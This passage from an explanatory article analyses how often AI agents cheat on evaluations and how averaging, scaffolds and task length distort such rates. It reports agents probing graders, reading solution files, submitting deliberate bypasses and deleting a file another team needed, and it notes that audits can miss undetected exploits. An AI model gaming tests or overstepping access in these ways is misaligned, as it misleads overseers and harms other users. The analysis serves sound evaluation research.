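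Users can change a model's reasoning effort, the amount of thinking it does before it acts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens, and the other models at their developers' "low" and "high" settings. All six models gamed their tests more often at high effort. The error bars overlapped for three of them, but overlap doesn't rule out a difference. If effort made no difference, all six results would point in the same direction 1 time in 32.

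However, every model had at least one setting in which it gamed less with more reasoning. In the sales setting, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales at high effort, whereas o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. With reasoning turned off, both Claude models had rates at least as high as at any other level. A ranking that compares one model at high effort with another at low effort may therefore partly reflect the difference in effort.

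### Long software projects

SWE-Marathon gives a comparison on much longer work. Its 1,300 runs came from nine models in 13 combinations of model and scaffold, each of which attempted all 20 projects five times. Desai and colleagues gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1, which determines its tier:

| Tier | Definition | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Score of at least 0.3: the agent probed the grader, read a solution file or drafted a bypass | 13.8% |
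| Exploit | Score of at least 0.85: the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass | 10.2% |
| Successful | An exploit-tier run that earned the reward | 0% |

The tiers are nested, so about three quarters of the runs with an attempt went on to submit a bypass.

The zero in the last row partly reflects the method. The audit can find an exploit only if it leaves traces in the record or sets off one of the grader's alarms. An exploit that did neither, and fooled the grader, would look like a legitimate success. The audit caught all 132 known bypasses, but even if these are a fair sample of all bypasses, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.8%. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their exploit rates as lower bounds.

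GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its 200 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for about 96 of the 132 bypasses. MiniMax M2.7 was the only model with none, but it had just 100 runs, so its true rate could be as high as 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 had one bypass in 200 runs, which gives an upper limit of 2.8%, so the data don't show that MiniMax M2.7 has a lower rate than Claude Opus 4.7.

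The 4-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is also within the noise, with an interval from −4 to 12. The true uncertainty is larger, because the attempts were concentrated in projects that rebuild existing software, and each model attempted every project five or ten times. A few projects could therefore account for most of a model's exploits.

The scaffold complicates all these comparisons. Desai and colleagues ran four models, including GPT-5.5, in both a commercial scaffold and Terminus 2, an open one. The other five models ran in only one kind. A model's overall rate therefore reflects the scaffolds it ran in. Comparing the seven models that ran in Terminus 2 is fairer, if the exploit counts come only from those runs.

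In a separate analysis of failed runs, reward hacking accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's failures in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 57% (24 of 42) in Terminus 2. The scaffold may have a large effect, but the two setups also differed in prompts, tools and context window, which was 400,000 tokens in Codex and one million in Terminus 2.

The share of failures due to reward hacking can change without any change in cheating. For example, 24 hacks are 57% of 42 failures but would be 24% of 100. Stopping too early accounted for 15% of GPT-5.5's failures in Codex, and every additional honest failure like these lowers that share. The classification also labels a failed run as reward hacking whenever the run shows signs of cheating, even if the agent ran out of time.

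The share of all runs that contain an exploit would be a better measure, but the published failure counts aren't enough to calculate it. The analysis started from 746 failed runs on ten projects. Thirteen combinations with five runs each on ten projects total only 650 runs, so some of the failures must come from outside the main 1,300 runs. To isolate the scaffold's effect, an evaluator would compare exploits per run for the same model on the same projects under different scaffolds. Testing for a model-by-scaffold interaction would then show whether changing the scaffold also changes the ranking.

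### The same models on different tests

AISI's cybersecurity tests also include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. In these tests GPT-5.5 cheated 1.25 times as often as Claude Opus 4.7, but in SWE-Marathon it submitted bypasses 52 times as often.

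The largest difference among these four models is 5.1 points, between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. If the runs are independent, the confidence interval is 1.0 to 9.1 points and the p-value is about 0.02. That is significant if the comparison was chosen in advance, but not after a Bonferroni correction for the six possible pairs. AISI found cheating in all its capability evaluations, but it would be hard to tell from these four rates alone which model cheats least.

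The prompt can affect cheating rates as much as the choice of model does. In the Dreadnode audit by Kouremetis and colleagues, a strict enough prompt lowered the average share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the 22 models cheated more after a warning. Since prompts don't affect all models equally, two evaluators could rank the same models differently simply because only one of their prompts forbids cheating.

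NIST's figures on cheating come from benchmarks with different sets of models and different numbers of runs, and NIST similarly advises against reading them as absolute claims about any model. Some broad patterns still recur. For instance, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found their lowest rates in Claude models, and their highest in xAI's Grok 4.

### Models from late 2026

The most current comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks for 20 models, with these results among them:

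| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is the average of the model's rates in 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Neither source gives the total number of runs per model. The total can't be 25 × 5 = 125, because then every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%, and 1.1% and 62.8% are not. Some scenarios presumably have several variants.

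Faisal gives an interval for only one model, Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%. That is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. If the other scores are equally precise, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% correspond to about one and six exploits in 140 runs, a difference with a p-value of about 0.12. The ranking therefore clearly separates the top from the bottom, but not first place from fifth or sixth. Because all the models face the same scenarios, a paired analysis could be more precise. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment, which would allow at least a rough paired analysis.

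Two models can both score 4% and behave very differently. One might cheat in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, while the other cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario.

Gray Swan's scores aren't comparable with RHB's, even apart from the newer models. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. RHB's categories focus on attempts to get around the evaluation, so they might not include this kind of behavior.

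The tracker's overview gives a single score per model, not broken down by task length. Readers therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra would still cheat in only 0.8% of runs if the tasks had seven dependent steps, or whether its gap with Gemini 3.8 Flash would grow or shrink. Gray Swan could find out by running the same models on short and long versions of the same scenarios and testing whether the effect of length differs between models.

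## Why an average over models can mislead

RHB's 13 models have an unweighted mean overall exploit rate of 4.6%, but few are close to it. Six have rates of 0.9% or less, two are near 4%, and five are at 6.8% or above. The median is 3.9%. The standard deviation across models is 4.7 percentage points, more than the mean, and chance accounts for only about 1.2 of those points.

The mean also depends heavily on which models are included. Without the two Claude 4.5 models it would be 5.4%, and without o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero it would be 3.1%.

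An average describes a group much better when its members have similar rates. The Next Web gives cheating rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7. These four rates average 11.8%, and each is within 2.7 points of that average. Only four of RHB's 13 models are that close to the mean for all 13.

### The average in the hardening experiment

Thaman also reports averages for the experiment that compared the baseline version of RHB with the hardened one. It tested four defences, separately and together:

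| Defences | Average exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Stricter checks between steps | 4.4% |
| No access to metadata and other leftover files | 4.1% |
| Protected scoring files and strict parsing of answers | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each defence blocked its share of exploits independently of the others, all four together would leave 1.3%. The measured 0.8% is slightly lower, which supports Thaman's view that the defences complement each other.

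The share of tasks solved fell by 0.4 percentage points with all four defences in place. The width of Thaman's confidence interval for the fall in exploits suggests about 3,300 runs in each condition. With that many runs, the margin of error on the change in success rate is just under two points, so the defences might lower the success rate by up to about two points, but probably not more.

The average fall of 5.7 points can't apply to every model. Six models cheat in less than 1% of standard runs, so their rates couldn't fall by even one point. The five models with the highest rates account for 81% of the 13-model mean, and most of the improvement presumably came from them. The paper doesn't report each model's rate in the hardened version, so readers can't tell whether any model cheated more there.

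The paper describes its baseline figure of 6.5% as "averaged across all models and tasks", but the rates it reports for the same 13 models average 4.6%. With more than 3,000 runs behind each figure, the gap is about 3.4 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

A different mix of task families can't explain the 6.5% figure. Performance optimisation, the family with the highest rates, averages only 5.4% across the models, so no weighting of the four families reaches 6.5%.

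Including hard variants could raise the average reward-hacking rate. Hard variants average 9.2%, so a sample with 42% hard steps would average 6.5%. But the success rate in the hardening experiment (83.2%) is almost the same as the average on the standard sweep (83.1%). If agents solved hard steps ten percentage points less often than standard ones, the mixed sample would have a success rate of about 79%.

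Unequal numbers of runs per model fit the success rate better. If the five models with the highest exploit rates supplied 62% of the runs instead of 38%, the average exploit rate would be 6.5% and the success rate 83.7%. But Thaman mentions no such weighting, and the number of runs is about what a full pass over all 13 models would produce, so the source of the 6.5% is unclear. The comparison between the two versions is still useful as long as both used the same mix of models and tasks, but the 6.5% shouldn't serve as RHB's general exploit rate.

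### A mixture can look like a falling risk

Averages cause a subtler problem when an evaluator estimates the hazard, the risk of a first exploit at each step among runs that are still clean. Suppose half of the models never cheat and the other half cheat with a probability of 10% at every step. The evaluator runs equal numbers of chains with each model and pools the results:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
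|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clean runs from models that cheat | 50% | 47% | 45% | 42% | 40% | 37% | 35% |
| Pooled hazard | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 3.5% |

The pooled hazard falls by almost a third, although no model changes its behaviour. Runs from models that cheat drop out of the calculation at their first exploit, so the remaining runs come increasingly from models that never cheat.

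Demographers have long known this effect. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of people released from prison, whose rate of reoffending declines with time. The rate can decline even if each person's risk stays constant, because an incorrigible group with a high risk returns to prison first, leaving a reformed group with a low risk. In their numerical illustration, 80% of the population has a hazard of 6% and the rest have a hazard of 1%. The observed hazard starts at 5% and gradually approaches 1%.

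Selection can also hide a real increase in risk. Vaupel and Yashin construct populations in which the risk rises steadily for everyone susceptible, but the hazard observed across the whole population rises and then falls because a small group is immune. Divorce rates also rise and then fall, and Vaupel and Yashin point out that this need not mean marriages are shakiest after a few years.

Comparisons between groups can also reverse. If the mixed models in the table come from one developer, and a second developer's models all have a constant hazard of 4.5%, the second developer looks better at the first two steps and worse from the fourth onwards. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the first developer's models become more honest during long tasks, when the models that cheat have already done so.

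RHB's models differ enough for averaging over them to matter. If each model's overall exploit rate were its constant risk per step, the pooled hazard would fall from 4.6% at the first step to 3.4% at the seventh. That fall is too small to explain why RHB's average curve levels off after five steps, because the curve would keep rising at a hazard of 3.4%. A mixture of constant risks also can't produce the jump at five steps, because it can only make the pooled hazard fall.

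### Jumps that disappear and trends that no model has

Averaging can also erase a sudden change. Here five invented models each jump from 0% to 20%, at different chain lengths:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
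| Model D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Model E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Average | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% |

The average rises in a straight line from the second step, although no individual model follows that pattern. Someone who saw only the average would look for a gradual cause, such as fatigue or a context window filling up, and miss whatever triggers the jumps in individual models.

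The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that infinitely many different sets of individual learning curves can produce the same mean curve, as *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts. People who learn to sort objects by a rule may discover it suddenly but at different times, so the group's average makes learning look gradual. *Slow or sudden*, a review of animal learning, similarly argues that group averages hide how quickly many animals go from novice to expert.

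Smoothing along the horizontal axis has a similar effect. In a study of 20 subjects, *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* shows that a moving average across session breaks produced a smooth curve that hid the effects of the breaks. An evaluator who merges neighbouring chain lengths to get larger samples, such as four with five and six with seven, could blur a jump in the same way.

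RHB's average curve jumps at five steps, so some of its models must have jumped there too. But a five-point rise in the pooled rate is only about three more chains out of 65, which could come from three models.

A different error arises when the mix of models changes with chain length. Suppose an evaluator has a fixed budget for each length and therefore runs an expensive reasoning model mostly on short chains:

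| Steps | Cheap model | Reasoning model | All chains pooled | Equal weight per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 50 (2%) | 90 of 450 (20%) | 91 of 500 (18.2%) | 11% |
| 4 | 15 of 250 (6%) | 60 of 250 (24%) | 75 of 500 (15.0%) | 15% |
| 7 | 45 of 450 (10%) | 14 of 50 (28%) | 59 of 500 (11.8%) | 19% |

Both models cheat more on longer chains, but the pooled rate falls from 18.2% to 11.8%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Giving each model equal weight at every length restores the upward trend.

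RHB avoids this error by running five chains per model at each length. The error could still occur if an analyst dropped failed chains, because some models fail long chains more often than others. It also occurs when a later study adds new models but tests them only on long tasks.

### What one curve over different tasks can show

Task instances also differ, so a separate curve for each model doesn't remove the mixture problem. This was the central issue in a dispute about how agents' success rates decline with task length.

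Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple rule fitted METR's data on task success and human working time fairly well. The rule is that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under this rule, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that succeeds at half of one-day tasks would therefore succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks.

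The rule predicts that the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to the data, the Weibull distribution, which allows the risk to change over time. The probability of completing a task of length t is

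S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an additional parameter always fits at least as well.

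That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models faced largely the same tasks. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the fitted k will be lower for every model. Averaging the curves of tasks with different constant risks gives a curve that declines more slowly at long durations, as if the risk fell over time. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to the original paper. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) discusses the same mathematics in forgetting, where an average of exponential curves tends towards a power function.

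Zhao proved a formal version of this warning in November 2026. The theorem assumes that all tasks share one basic pattern of risk, multiplied by a factor for each task's difficulty, and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Under these conditions, a fitted Weibull curve gives only a lower limit on the true k within tasks. A fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a risk that falls as each task goes on (k = 0.6), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). When Zhao simulated tasks with constant risk and widely varying difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53.

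### How repeated runs help

Running the same task more than once provides some of the missing information. Suppose a model runs seven-step chains in two scenarios. In the first, all instances are alike and the hazard falls from 5.0% to 3.5%, as in the mixture table. In the second, half of the instances contain no weakness that the agent can find, and in the other half it cheats with a constant probability of 10% per step. Both scenarios give the same exploit curve, with 73.9% of seven-step chains clean.

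If the evaluator runs each instance twice, the two scenarios give different results. When all instances are alike, both runs are clean in 0.739², or 54.6%, of cases. When half of the instances are safe, both runs are clean in 61.4% of cases, because a safe instance is clean on every run.

Zhao shows that, in the Weibull model, two runs of a task at length t are as likely to both succeed as one run at length 2^(1/k) × t, because adding a second run and multiplying the length by 2^(1/k) both double the risk. If the risk within tasks is constant (k = 1), two runs at four hours are as likely to both succeed as one run at eight hours. If k is 2, they are as likely to both succeed as one run at about 5.7 hours. An evaluator can therefore estimate k from the horizontal distance between the success curves for one run and two runs.

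The estimate also assumes that two runs of the same task are independent given the task's difficulty. If runs launched together share a server fault, their results agree too often and the estimated k is too high. Interpreting k as a change within a task also requires the prefix assumption about shared early steps. That assumption failed in all four of Zhao's arithmetic experiments, in the direction that makes k look too high. Another of Zhao's theorems shows that final outcomes can't reveal such a failure if they fit some model in which the assumption holds. They usually do fit one when longer tasks have lower success rates.

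The method gave no support for a falling hazard when applied to METR's data, since no interval in the main analyses lay entirely below k = 1. In the newer data release, the intervals for nine of ten leading models lay entirely above 1, which would mean a rising hazard, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The evidence for a falling hazard was therefore weaker than Ord believed in February. The case for a rising hazard depends on which tasks the analyst includes and on an assumption known to fail elsewhere.

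### From failures to exploits

The same algebra applies with "first exploit" in place of "failure" and "clean" in place of "successful", so a single exploit curve over different tasks has the same limitation, in one direction only. If the curve rises more slowly than a constant risk would produce, the risk within each task may still be constant or rising. Differences between equally varied sets of tasks can't explain a faster rise, although a change in the type of step can.

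The estimates of k for success don't apply to reward hacking, because an agent may become more likely to fail late in a task without becoming more likely to cheat, or the reverse.

Runs that end early also need different treatment in an analysis of exploits than in an analysis of success. A run that crashes at the second step counts as a failure when measuring success, but as free of exploits when measuring exploits. Repeated crashes on a difficult instance could therefore make it look safe.

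Exploits are also rarer than failures, which makes repeated runs less informative. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 five-step instances twice each, and the agent exploits at RHB's average rate of 8.1%. About eight instances should have exploits in both runs if the agent cheats on the same ones every time, but fewer than one should if all instances are equally likely to elicit an exploit. The experiment can distinguish these extremes but would often miss moderate differences between instances. RHB can't support even this comparison, because Thaman describes five instances per model at each length and no repeated runs.

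### When an average is the right figure

Someone estimating how many exploits to expect across many jobs needs an average weighted by how often each model is used. If a company gives 80% of its jobs to a model with an exploit rate of 0.6% and 20% to a model with a rate of 11.8%, it should expect exploits in 0.8 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 11.8%, or 2.8%, of its jobs. The unweighted mean is 6.2%, more than twice as high.

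The weights should reflect task length too. If the company gives all its long jobs to the second model, it needs that model's rate on long tasks. An average over all lengths would be lower than that rate if exploits become more common as tasks get longer.

An unweighted average is also reasonable for testing a change to the environment, provided the same models run the same tasks before and after. It then shows whether the change helped this set of models overall. It is much less useful for predicting the effect on a particular model, especially one that rarely cheated before the change.

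The confidence interval for an average shows how precisely a study measured the mean, but a new model's rate can fall well outside it. If the 13 models in RHB were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for that population's mean would be about 1.7% to 7.4%. A simple distribution fitted to the 13 rates puts 95% of new models between about 0.1% and 17%. A buyer choosing one new model needs the second range, although developers don't release models at random and newer models may be quite different.

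### Keeping the models separate

The safest presentation is a separate curve for each model, showing the number of exploits, the number of chains and an interval at every point. Thaman plots a separate curve for each model, with o3 in black and the other 12 in grey, but gives no intervals. With five chains per point, the intervals would cover much of the plot, and readers could see how little they can conclude from each curve.

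A hierarchical model offers a compromise between 13 noisy curves and one average. It gives each model its own curve but assumes that the curves come from a common distribution. Let x be the number of exploits that model m commits in n chains of length L, counting at most one per chain, and let F be its true any-exploit rate:

x_mL ~ Binomial(n_mL, F_mL)

log(−log(1 − F_mL)) = a_m + b_m log L

(a_m, b_m) ~ Normal(μ, Σ)

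The first line describes chance variation in the counts. In the second, the intercept a_m sets the model's risk on a single step, and the slope b_m describes how the risk grows with length. A slope of 1 means a constant risk per step, so b_m plays the same role as k in the Weibull curve. The third line describes the population of models. The vector μ contains the average intercept and slope, and the matrix Σ contains their spread and correlation. A positive correlation would mean that models with a higher risk on a single step also tend to have a risk that rises more steeply with length.

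The curve at the average intercept describes a typical model, not the average of the models' curves. If the typical risk on one step is 1% and the logarithm of the risk has a standard deviation of 1.3 across models, the mean risk is about 2.3%. A few models with high rates raise the mean but hardly affect the typical value.

### Partial pooling and outliers

Fitting the model moves each estimate towards the group, and it moves the estimates with little data furthest. Statisticians call this partial pooling. A simpler version, for a single chain length, shows how it works. The spread of RHB's overall rates implies that the group average should count for about as much as 19 additional chains. With an average rate of 8.1% at five steps, the estimate for a model with x exploits in n chains is

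(x + 19 × 0.081) / (n + 19)

| Exploits | Measured rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 6.4% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 10.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 27.2% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 18.1% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 85.3% |

For most models this improves the estimate. A model with one exploit in five chains has a raw rate of 20%, but its true rate is probably closer to 10%, because most models in the group have low rates.

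The estimate can be badly wrong for an unusual model. A model that cheats in all five of its chains gets an estimate of 27%, although it probably cheats most of the time. If Claude Opus 4.5's five chains are clean, the same formula gives it a rate of 6.4%, even though it had no exploits in about 275 observations overall. The full hierarchical model would estimate Claude's rate more accurately because it also uses the results at other lengths, but it would still pull the estimates for extreme models towards the middle.

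A normal distribution of intercepts is a doubtful choice for RHB because many of the models form a low group and a high group, with few in between. The evaluator can give reasoning models their own average intercept, so that o3's estimate moves towards the other reasoning models (about 9% on average) instead of towards GPT-4o. The evaluator can also use a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, which pulls outliers less strongly towards the average. Either way, the evaluator should report the raw counts next to the estimates and check that results simulated from the fitted model sometimes include models as extreme as the real ones.

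Slopes are an even greater problem than intercepts. With 35 chains per model, RHB has almost no information about how individual slopes differ. The fitted curves would probably all have nearly the same slope because the analysis assumes that the slopes come from a common distribution, and a reader might conclude that length affects every model equally. Wide intervals on the individual slopes, and on the spread between them, would show that the slopes could still differ substantially.

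The model above also assumes that all instances are alike. If they differ, each b_m may be too low, for the same reason as Hamilton's k. An evaluator with repeated runs can separate an instance's difficulty from the effect of length by adding a term u_i for each instance i to the second line. Without repeated runs, the data contain little information about u_i, and the estimated slopes depend on what the evaluator assumes about it.
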